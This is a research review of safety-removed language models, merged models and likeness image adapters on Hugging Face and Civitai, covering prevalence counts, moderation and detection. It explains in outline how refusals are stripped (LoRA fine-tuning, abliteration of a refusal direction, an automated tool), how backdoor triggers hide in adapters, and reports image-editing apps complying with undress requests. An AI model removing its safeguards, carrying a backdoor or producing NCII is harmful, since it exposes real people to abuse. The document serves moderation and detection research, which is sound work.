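# Safety-Removing Adapters and Merged Models on Public AI Hubs: Prevalence, Moderation and Detection

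## Adapters, merged models and the hubs that share them

Public AI hubs are websites where anyone can upload an AI model for others to download and run. Many uploads modify a model that a company or laboratory released earlier. Some of these modifications remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, or specialise it for content that the law or the hub forbids. Users share them either as a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes to add to the released model, or as a merged model, a complete model that already includes the changes. What the uploaded file contains partly determines how common such uploads are, what a hub can do about them and whether software can detect them.

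### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in rectangular tables (matrices). To produce text, a program turns the words so far into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another and ends with a probability for each possible next word. The developer trains the model by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights until the predictions improve. Image generators also use weights, but they turn random noise into a picture step by step. The base model is the released model from which an adapter or altered version starts. Once its developer publishes the weights, anybody can load, run and change them.

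Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse some requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on people's judgements, then use its scores to steer the first model towards the answers people prefer. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the weights directly from the preferences, without the scoring model. Both methods build refusal into the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can also put filters around it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has downloaded the weights can switch such filters off. The refusal built into the weights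 remains, but further fine-tuning can remove it.

Some models that answer harmful requests were never trained to refuse them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts any language model without proper content filters and ethical safeguards as "uncensored", and the most downloaded item on its list is a general-purpose base model that its developer released without moderation. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers only techniques that intentionally remove safeguards. The term "safety-removed model" fits only this narrower group, models deliberately altered so that they no longer refuse.

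### The LoRA formula and its arithmetic

Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, so each result is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a way round this. They freeze the original matrix W₀, learn only a correction ΔW, and force that correction to be the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA, so that W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. Each column of B and the matching row of A form one pattern, roughly "when the input looks like this, push the output that way", and the rank is the number of such patterns the correction can hold.

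A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in mid-sized language models, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the full matrix. For a square matrix of width d and an adapter of rank r, this share is 2r/d, so it doubles when the rank doubles and shrinks as models get wider. Rank 16 is a realistic choice because it is the most common rank in the survey of image adapters in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026).

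Hu and colleagues hypothesized that so few numbers are enough because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", even when the model is huge. On GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices 12,288 wide. At rank 4, and with corrections to only some of the matrices, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because adapted versions share one copy of the base model, a hundred of them take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full versions. The memory needed for training also fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

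To swap adapters, a user subtracts one correction, BA, from the model's weights and adds another, B′A′, so that the same base model does a different job. Users can also combine adapters by adding corrections of the same shape, as in W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, usually with a multiplier to set the strength of each. The combination may work poorly, because the makers trained the corrections separately and the patterns can interfere. Combining adapters also complicates moderation, because a user may be the first to put a style adapter and a face adapter together, and may do so on their own computer, where no hub can intervene. An adapter does nothing without a base model whose matrices have the right shape, and it normally needs the model on which its maker trained it or a close relative.

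### From adapter to merged model to repackaged copy

To merge an adapter into a model, somebody computes W₀ + BA once and saves the sum. Hu and colleagues intended this as a convenience, since the merged weights run exactly as fast as the original ones. The new file is as large as the base model and no longer stores B and A separately. Someone who has both models can subtract the base weights from the merged weights to recover BA, apart from rounding, if the weights have not been changed in any other way.

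"Merged model" also covers blends of several full models. The simplest blend is a weighted average, W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂, with λ between 0 and 1. According to *Model Merging* (2026), merging can require only choosing such coefficients, and end users can do it on consumer hardware. It also reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on a Hugging Face leaderboard for open language models. However, leaderboards attract people who chase scores, and merges are much rarer across the hub as a whole. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models and found far fewer merges than fine-tuned models, adapters or compressed versions.

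Merging models also blends their refusal behavior. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to one merged model and both of its parents. One parent answered 85% of them without refusing, the other 47%, and the merged model 58%. A merge with a safety-removed parent can therefore inherit part of the removal, even if its maker wanted that parent only for its prose style.

The last step is compression. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Sokhansanj notes that this can reduce accuracy somewhat but generally leaves the model good enough for practical use. File formats such as GGUF then let a home computer run the model from its ordinary memory when its graphics card has too little. The result is a repackaged copy of somebody else's model that runs on common machines.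 Compression does not bring the refusals back. In the sample that Lin and colleagues tested, compressed copies answered 68% of harmful prompts without refusing, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

Different people tend to do the different steps. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the accounts producing safety-removed models also redistribute compressed versions. A laboratory may release a base model, a hobbyist may remove its refusals, a second hobbyist may blend the result with a role-play model, and a third may compress the blend and post it under a new account. Laufer and colleagues found that the model card, the description an uploader writes for a model's page, is on average about half as long for a derived model as for its parent. A moderator who reads only the last card in the chain may find no mention of the removed refusals.

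### What the main hubs host

Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosts full models, adapters, merges and compressed copies for text, images and speech, along with the datasets used to train them. In its spring report, *State of Open Source*, Hugging Face (2026) put its size in 2025 at more than 2 million public models and 13 million users. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* gives a later count of 2.96 million public repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads. Uploaders can record which model theirs derives from and how, and Laufer and colleagues drew their family trees from those records. They found that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct descendants.

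Civitai focuses on image and video generation, and LoRA adapters make up much of what its users share. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer, with a registry of compressed models that it can download with a single command. Of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend safety-removed models, 10a Labs found that 43% mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face.

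ModelScope, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, is a general hub with a similar purpose to Hugging Face. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there, and considers Hugging Face the predominant source of language models, especially uncensored ones. However, a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified on Hugging Face had spread to other leading platforms.

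### Removed refusals, specialised image models and backdoors

Harmful uploads include language models with their refusals removed, image models specialised for prohibited content, and models with hidden backdoors. Discussions often treat these as the same problem, although in each case the weights are changed for a different reason and different people could be harmed.

Removing refusals from a language model adds little knowledge, but it makes the model produce on request text it could already have written. Fine-tuning can do this inexpensively even for large models. Sokhansanj cites a team that used LoRA to strip most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under 200 dollars. A cheaper method, abliteration, edits the weights directly without retraining. It grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024),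 which found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends largely on one direction in the model's internal activity. Without that direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and with more of it they refused harmless ones.

However, a later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares 11 sets of refusals and finds that they correspond to distinct directions, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals such as "I am not able to do that". The directions share a common core, but erasing one leaves other components of refusal in place. This may help explain why some models labelled "uncensored" still refuse certain requests, but it gives no reason to doubt that abliteration works well enough for the people who use it.

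Refusals can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues list harmless fine-tuning among the modifications that can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe at release. They cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Someone who trains a model on customer-service dialogues may therefore upload a version that refuses less without knowing it. A failed refusal test shows that the safety training has degraded, but showing intent requires other evidence, such as the uploader's own label or training data from which someone deleted the refusals.

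Developers limit open image generators, which do not normally refuse requests in words, mainly by leaving material out of the training data and by adding filters, which users can disable. A harmful adapter supplies the missing content, such as the likeness of a particular person or a type of sexual image. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute note that harmful fine-tuning can reintroduce what the selection of training data was meant to keep out. The technique that lets users generate pictures of their own dog also lets them make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of a real person, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

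A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model with its refusals removed usually does what its label promises, but a backdoored model behaves normally in casual use, so it can deceive the person who downloads it or a moderator who tries it out. A trigger word alone doesn't prove that an adapter has a backdoor, since many innocent image adapters use a made-up word to call up their subject. Africa and colleagues therefore looked for a rare trigger word combined with training that preserves ordinary behaviour when the word is absent, which is more suspicious. They found this combination in 22 of 13,224 image adapters with detailed training records. Overt backdoors of this type seem to be rare, but the figure is weak evidence of how common careful attacks are, because attackers can tie the behaviour to ordinary words and control what the records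 show.

### Full models for text, adapters for images

Language models without refusals often circulate as full models, even where the maker used LoRA to train them. In the data that Sokhansanj collected from Hugging Face, the most common model size is 8.1 billion weights and the most common repository size is 15.8 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, 8.1 billion weights take up 16.2 gigabytes, so the typical upload appears to be a complete model; a rank-16 adapter for it would take up a small fraction of one gigabyte. About three quarters of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified are compressed copies, which also contain the whole model. They also found 492 models whose descriptions mention LoRA or its memory-saving variant QLoRA, but these mentions refer to how the models were trained, so it is unclear how many were shared as adapters.

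Customised image models circulate mostly as adapters of a few megabytes. Researchers can test a language model by asking it harmful questions and counting the refusals, but generating a test image with an adapter that may produce CSAM may itself be illegal, so investigators rely on descriptions, training records and the weights instead. The evidence on the two kinds of model barely overlaps, since Sokhansanj excludes image generators and Africa and colleagues survey only those. Neither body of evidence covers safety-removing adapters for language models. 10a Labs sorts its finds into original models, compressed copies, merges and datasets, with no separate class for adapters, so its totals can't be used to count them.

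## Counts of safety-removed language models

10a Labs published the most detailed count of safety-removed language models in September 2026. It found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with the removal of refusals, all posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is one uploader's page with its files, so the same model can be counted several times. About two thirds of the repositories are repackaged copies of models that somebody had already altered.

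### How 10a Labs searched and sorted

The researchers searched Hugging Face's model and dataset listings for 43 terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 more whose meaning depends on context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. They also collected every repository from 15 accounts known for producing many such models, which can catch uploads that a keyword search misses. This gave them 17,727 candidates.

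OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 5,367 of them, or 30%, as false hits. It classed 3,471 of the rest as originals, meaning that someone had deliberately changed the model's safety behaviour, and 8,164 as repackaged copies. The remainder were 547 merged models and 178 datasets that 10a Labs calls malicious. If GPT-5 sorted correctly, the raw search count was 43% too high.

10a Labs ran the classifier once and did not compare its labels with human ones. It also did not measure how many of the accepted repositories belonged in the count, or how many of the rejected ones did. A moderate error would probably not change the total much. If one accepted repository in ten were a mistake, more than 11,000 would remain. Errors in separating originals from copies would matter more. If a tenth of the repositories labeled as copies were originals, the number of originals would rise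 by almost a quarter, to about 4,290, and the number of copies per original would fall from 2.4 to 1.7.

### Who makes the copies

The figure of 2.4 copies per original matches the number of copies divided by the number of originals. Some copies probably derive from merges or from models older than January 2024, so the average for originals from this period may be slightly lower. The copies are spread very unevenly. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, more than nine each, compared with about 1.9 each for all the other originals. A copy's repository often holds the model at several levels of compression, so there are more files than copies.

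10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that produce safety-removed models and at least 1,011 that repackage them. Of the producers, 61% posted a single model, and the 22 most active made 31% of the originals. Repackaging is far more concentrated than production, and three accounts made 52% of all copies.

The account with the most copies posted 2,905, or 36% of the total. It runs a partly automated conversion service and takes requests from other users, with roughly 3,000 public discussions so far. The second, whose profile has since disappeared from Hugging Face, posted 936 and chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". The third posted 364, but it converts models of every kind and has more than 26,000 in all. 10a Labs reports that safety-removed models make up 6% of the third account's output, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%. The 10a Labs figures for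 the safety-removed share of each account's output, including 80% for the first account, therefore seem to cover only part of what the accounts have posted.

Earlier data show the same concentration. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which covers uploads up to 9 September 2025, the same account came first with 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of the recorded downloads. The 20 accounts with the most downloads hosted 54% of the repositories and received 86% of the downloads.

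10a Labs found no sign that the repackagers coordinate. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, found a surge across the hub in the popularity of accounts that compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. Most of these accounts have nothing to do with removing refusals. One community account received 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the last year of those records. Few people seem willing to convert models in bulk, which takes equipment and patience.

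When moderators delete an original model, its copies stay up under other accounts. Acting against a handful of repackagers would affect a large share of the supply at once, but a count of existing files can't show how quickly other accounts would upload replacements.

### Growth before and after an automated tool

The number of uploads had been rising for years. Lin and colleagues, who count copies and use a broader definition of "uncensored", found 42 new models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj found that growth was fastest in the second half of 2024 and had slowed by the summer of 2025, and suggested that it slowed because developers were releasing fewer notable base models for people to alter.

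Production jumped in late 2025, after a developer released a free tool that automates abliteration. The technique had previously required some knowledge of a model's internal workings. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. Producers posted about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

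The tool probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Its share of new originals was still 54% in the first quarter of 2026. At 338 new originals a month, that is about 183 made with the tool and 155 made in other ways, and 155 is well above the old average. Part of the difference may be growth that was already under way, since a 22-month average doesn't show any rise during that period. Some people who used the tool would have removed refusals by another method if it hadn't existed. But 21% of all originals carry no information about how their makers altered them, and some of those may also have been made with the tool.

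The tool also seems to have changed who takes part. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. People who used the tool posted an average of 4.6 models, compared with 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data without refusals. Just under half of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods. One account covered 72 families of base models in 79 days, which would be hard to do by hand.

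### Which base models people alter

In 10a Labs' data, 57% of the altered models are built on a Western base model, 38% on a Chinese one and 1% on one from elsewhere, with the rest unidentified. Among those with a Western base, 52% use Meta's Llama, 17% use Google's Gemma and 15% use models from the French company Mistral. Alibaba's Qwen is the base for 80% of the Chinese group. Llama and Qwen therefore each account for roughly 30% of the total.

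The share of new uploads built on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since moved between 43% and 51%. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports a similar shift, with Qwen's share rising from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. 10a Labs attributes the change to the availability of Qwen models rather than a preference for Chinese ones. The biggest producers' choices of base model fit that explanation. One takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two others start from Western models 83% and 69% of the time.

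A family that people often adapt for ordinary purposes will also turn up often among safety-removed models, so these counts don't show that Qwen's refusals are easier to remove than Llama's. A fair comparison would need each family's share of all modified models over the same months. Model size probably affects the counts too. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on a good laptop or an ordinary graphics card, make up 41% of the entries.

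### Applications on GitHub

10a Labs searched GitHub for applications of safety-removed models, using model names, terms that describe applications and topic tags. From 44,705 candidate repositories, it kept 1,643 applications that use a safety-removed model, recommend one or select one by default. Of these, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% are document-processing programs. Another 92, about 6%, offer sexual role-play or storytelling.

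10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It reports no harmless class, so a program that only summarises invoices counts as ambiguous if it runs on a safety-removed model.

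The 25% figure depends heavily on what one counts. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read through GitHub repositories by hand, and they judged 14 of 229 applications (6%) malicious. All 14 offered sexual role-play or storytelling, and the reviewers considered most of the others benign. 10a Labs searched more widely and several months later, and also counted programs that only recommend a safety-removed model. 10a Labs reports no human check of its labels, so the 6% figure has better support for the applications it covers, although that sample is small and older.

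Most of the applications have attracted little interest. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 applications have just over 11,600 stars in total, about seven each. More than a third of those stars belong to 109 applications built on one producer's models, and the rest average fewer than five each. Stars are a poor measure of harm, since one fraudster can do a lot of damage with a program that nobody else has noticed.

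About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, some months before the automated removal tool came out, so the tool can't have started it. 10a Labs links the acceleration to the maturing of Ollama's registry. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but applications built on ordinary open models may also have multiplied during those months, and 10a Labs doesn't compare the two groups. One family of safety-removed models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in the registry.

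Some of the activity is commercial. A company that sells access to AI models commissioned a safety-removed version of a Mistral model, and volunteers then posted 73 compressed copies of it on Hugging Face. Another 110 applications mention the messaging service Telegram, where a bot can offer a safety-removed model to people who would not install one themselves.

### Why other counts differ

Journalists and other researchers have published totals between about 6,000 and 12,000. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a May 2026 report by the US broadcaster NPR, put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hub hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags for abliteration, "uncensored" or the automated tool.

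| Source | Data up to | What the total includes | Total | Repackaged copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including base models that never had any | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories that match a broad list of keywords | 8,608 | At least 4,609 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories posted since January 2024, sorted by GPT-5 | 12,360 | 8,164 |
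| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 | Not given |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 | Not given |

The search terms explain part of the spread in the counts. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", but also for "unlock", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". A filter then removed image generators, speech systems and other models that do not write text, but no step checked whether each remaining model had lost its refusals, so a role-play model with its safety training intact could be counted. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models and found that they refused far less than unaltered ones, but the selection favoured models that looked modified. Since GPT-5 rejected 30% of the candidates in 10a Labs' search, Sokhansanj's 8,608 may well include many models that have not had their safety training removed.

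Lin and colleagues tried to identify uncensored models without relying only on labels. They collected 17,104 candidates from keyword searches, a directory of uncensored models and the models behind certain web applications. They built a graph linking each model to its parents and training datasets, then trained a neural network to infer whether a model was uncensored from its description and its neighbours in the graph. The network can flag a model that was fine-tuned from an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful answers, even if its description does not mention safeguards. It correctly classified 98.9% of models whose status was known, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. The researchers also ran 84 of the flagged models on harmful prompts and judged all of them uncensored.

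The 98.9% figure may be optimistic for the hub as a whole, because the known labels came from tags, directories and descriptions. The test could therefore include few, if any, of the hardest cases, in which an uploader discloses neither the alteration nor the parent model. Their total also includes unaltered general-purpose base models, as well as models from 2022 and 2023, which fall outside 10a Labs' period. This helps explain why they found more copies by July 2025 than 10a Labs did by March 2026.

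Excluding copies brings the three research counts closer together, leaving 2,951 models in Lin and colleagues' count, at most 3,999 in Sokhansanj's, and 4,018 originals and merges in 10a Labs'. The agreement is partly luck, because the counts cover different periods and use different definitions, but it suggests that the number of separately made models was in the low thousands and that most of the larger totals consist of repackaged copies. Even those thousands may include near duplicates, because if two people apply the same method to the same base model, both results are counted as originals.

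The journalists' figures come from narrower searches for the word "abliterated". These miss models whose makers removed refusals by fine-tuning, although WYSU cites a US counterterrorism research centre, NCITE, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those made by other methods. The searches probably also include compressed copies, which tend to keep the original model's name. Lin and colleagues, who classified models by how they were made, found only 548 abliterated models in mid-2025 because they counted compressed copies separately. The tenfold rise that NPR reported is therefore good evidence that the method has spread, but not a reliable measure of how many distinct models exist.

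The increase from 6,000 in May to 6,500 in July is a poor measure of growth over those two months because the July figure covers more labels. A search of the live site also misses repositories that are no longer online. The disappearance of the second-largest repackager alone removed 936 repositories that 10a Labs had counted.

### Unlabelled models, the size of the hub and downloads

All of these counts depend partly on what uploaders disclose. The searches probably cover openly advertised models fairly well, since people who want others to find a safety-removed model have a reason to label it, but they may miss models altered for private use or passed off as ordinary. 10a Labs also left out ModelScope, private repositories and direct downloads from other sites. Its searches for common Chinese, Japanese and Korean terms hit GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per query, so it expects the true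 number of applications in languages other than English to be higher.

Safety-removed models make up a small share of the models on Hugging Face. When Sokhansanj counted 8,608, the hub had over 2 million models, so the share was about 0.4%. 10a Labs' total from March, excluding datasets, would also be about 0.4% of the 3,192,960 models listed on Hugging Face's *Models* page by autumn 2026. The share among language models must be higher, because the hub's total also includes image generators, speech systems and small models that only sort or search text.

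Download counts are a better sign of reach than the number of models, but they measure it poorly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses records that count at most one download per user, model and day, and still treats the result only as a rough indicator of attention. Automated software can download the same model repeatedly without anybody using it, and one person can download a file once and then run it for years or pass it on to many others. Hugging Face's public counters are less precise than those records, and the company does not publish how many different people are behind the downloads.

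Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, excluding 837 repositories without download figures. One popular version of Qwen with its safety training intact had 38.4 million. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. But the ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of that total, and several of them are general-purpose releases. Only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

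The share of downloads that goes to repackaged copies is also unclear. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and concluded that most users prefer the uncompressed versions. The 10.1% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj counted any repository without a compression label as uncompressed. The repackager that leads 10a Labs' list alone received 21.5% of all downloads, more than any other account.

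### The unknown share of adapters

No published count separates safety-removing adapters for language models from full models. 10a Labs has no category for adapters, Lin and colleagues recorded only which makers mentioned LoRA, and Sokhansanj flagged merges and one compressed-model format but not adapters.

The share of safety-removed language models that circulate as adapters is unknown. It should be possible to count the adapters by checking the repositories that 10a Labs found against the lineage records that Laufer and colleagues used to tell adapters from other derived models, although this would miss adapters whose uploaders left the record blank.

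## Counts and tests of image adapters

Adapters that make an image generator reproduce a particular person are easier to count than safety-removing adapters for language models, because uploaders usually put the person's name on the file. Around the end of 2024, Civitai hosted about 34,000 of these adapters, most of them depicting women. How often people used them to make sexual images is much harder to determine, because an adapter normally runs on the downloader's own computer.

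### Likeness models on Civitai and Hugging Face

Civitai let uploaders tag a model "Celebrity". In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model with that tag and found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site launched in November 2022. Almost all the models they checked initially were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so they counted the whole set as deepfake models. Four in five also had a LoRA tag.

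Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a separate "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records. On 19 January 2025 their collection held 231,252 models, of which 221,304 were adapters, including some types other than LoRA. The flag appeared on 33,804 of the adapters, or 15%. The two totals differ by less than 2%, so a large error in either is less likely. They mostly cover the same files, so adding them together would count many files twice.

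The celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts posted only one model, and one posted 975. The 100 most popular models received 1.43 million downloads, almost a tenth of the total, and 97 of them depicted women.

Wagner and Cetinic identified the people depicted by the adapters by extracting names from the file names and asking three language models who each person was. They kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender, which left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers came second among women. The method can recognise only people with a public record, so it would miss an adapter of somebody's colleague or classmate. Hawkins and colleagues found more than a thousand celebrity models tagged with references to Instagram, and one of the people depicted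 had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The widely quoted figure that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a smaller sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand. They searched both hubs for models with "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" (one family of open image generators) or "Flux" (a newer family) in the name. They dropped rarely downloaded models and plain copies of base models, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. Their counts for the two families add up to 2,081 likeness models, meaning models made to depict an identifiable person, though the paper gives the total as 2,083.

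| Hand-labelled sample, December 2024 | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Likeness models | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Models with openly sexual names | 222 (4.3%) | 397 (3.9%) |
| Downloads of likeness models | 78,000 a month | 1.48 million in total |
| Downloads of openly sexual models | 703,000 a month | 730,000 in total |

Civitai was then the main source of likeness models, which it banned in 2025. On Hugging Face, models that advertised sexual content received about nine times as many downloads as likeness models. The two hubs' download figures can't be compared directly, because Hugging Face counts downloads from the latest month and Civitai counts them over a model's whole life. The Civitai sample also contains only LoRA adapters, while the Hugging Face sample includes full models.

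Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux adapters in the sample depicted real people. Flux probably contributed to the increase because it produced better pictures than earlier open models and was cheap to adapt. However, uploads had been growing before its release.

### Data, hardware and paid requests

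Many uploaders report training a likeness adapter on as few as 20 photographs, though some of the most popular adapters used about 200. Many people have 20 photographs of themselves on a public social media account. Hawkins and colleagues cite a video tutorial that advertises training in 15 minutes on a top-end consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. That time probably excludes choosing photographs and failed attempts. The researchers took these training figures from model pages and tutorials and did not train an adapter themselves.

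People without the equipment or patience to make a model or picture themselves could post a "bounty" on Civitai, describing what they wanted and offering a reward for it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 2,984 were for a LoRA adapter, which the buyer could reuse, and 1,475 were for finished images. The average reward was between five and six dollars. Real people were the subject of 323 requests, 289 of which concerned women.

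### Sexual content and signs of intent

Civitai rates every posted image on a scale similar to film ratings. In the 40.6 million images Wagner and Cetinic collected, the share they class as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These percentages probably include much milder material than the phrase suggests, because elsewhere in the paper they apply the label to everything above the lowest rating, and the next rating covers revealing clothes and light gore. They also note that automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. The rise is more reliable than the percentages themselves, as long as Civitai rated images the same way throughout.

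Many of the 30 most downloaded adapters also implied pornographic themes, and the name of one with more than 360,000 downloads referred to digitally undressing people.

It is harder to tell how many likeness adapters their makers intended for sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "sexy" on 14.5% of the celebrity models, but "nude" on only 77 models and "nsfw" on 46. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the more explicit tags. However, "sexy" is weak evidence that a model was meant for making intimate images. Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all Civitai models tagged "woman", a higher share than among the celebrity models. They suggest that uploaders add popular tags to attract attention.

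Some uploaders were more direct. One wrote that an adapter depicting an adult performer had been trained on explicit pictures and tended to produce them. In the hand-labelled sample, 257 models (12%) counted as both likeness and sexual models, usually because the person depicted works in adult entertainment, which does not amount to consent to synthetic images. Ghosh and colleagues classed 24 (7%) of the paid requests for real people as openly adult.

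By these measures, between 7% and 15% of likeness models and requests are openly sexual. The share that people use to make sexual images could be much higher or lower. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody has tracked how people use a sample of adapters after downloading them.

### How a likeness adapter can produce intimate images

A likeness adapter reproduces a particular person's appearance. It may have been trained only on red-carpet photographs, and may produce only portraits on an ordinary base model. A second adapter, trained on drawings or consenting performers, may produce a type of sexual image without depicting any identifiable person. A user who combines the two on one base model can generate non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of the person in the first adapter. A moderator who reviews each upload separately would see a portrait tool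 and a tool for lawful pornography.

The second adapter may be unnecessary, because many full models on Civitai already tend to produce nudity. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most popular ones with the single word "woman" and then "man", using identical settings. The women were mostly nude, and the men often wore professional clothes. Every model started from the same random noise, so this is a small test, but it suggests that a likeness adapter on a popular base model could produce a nude picture the user had not asked for.

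Likeness adapters also have legitimate uses. An actor might license one to a film studio, and many people want portraits of themselves. In four of the paid requests, the buyer claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse, but neither Civitai's users nor Ghosh and colleagues could check. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the depicted person's consent on any of the model cards they examined. Some creators may have obtained consent without saying so, but it is unlikely that the account with 975 celebrity models had permission for each. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that a person may object to a nonsexual synthetic image.

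Whether an adapter is harmful depends partly on the model, other adapters and instructions that a user combines with it. The count of 34,000 models is a reasonable measure of how many tools were available, but it doesn't measure how many people suffered abuse.

### Hosted apps that edit photographs

Many people who make intimate images never download an adapter. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) divides the technologies behind NCII into 11 categories. It distinguishes between image models, the interfaces that let non-technical people use them, and the developer platforms that host the files. Hugging Face acts as a developer platform when it distributes an adapter, but it also hosts interfaces, which it calls Spaces. These are user-uploaded apps that visitors use through a web browser while the computing happens elsewhere.

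An image-editing Space takes the person's appearance from one uploaded photograph, so the user doesn't need a training set or a graphics card. Hugging Face can require checks on each request and picture while the app runs on its servers, which it can't do for a downloaded adapter.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited these apps for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to review the source code of the apps that output images or video. They found that 3% of these apps checked finished output, and none checked users' instructions or uploaded pictures. A code review can miss filters that run inside the model or on an outside service, and they give no error rate for theirs.

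The researchers then tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, giving each an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain instruction to undress them. Seven complied. The researchers ran this test by hand, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Because the person in the picture did not exist, the test produced no actual NCII, but a model that edits an artificial photograph this way would very probably do the same to a real one. The test shows that leading editors often fail to refuse such requests, but nine models and one instruction are too few to estimate how many editors across the hub would also comply.

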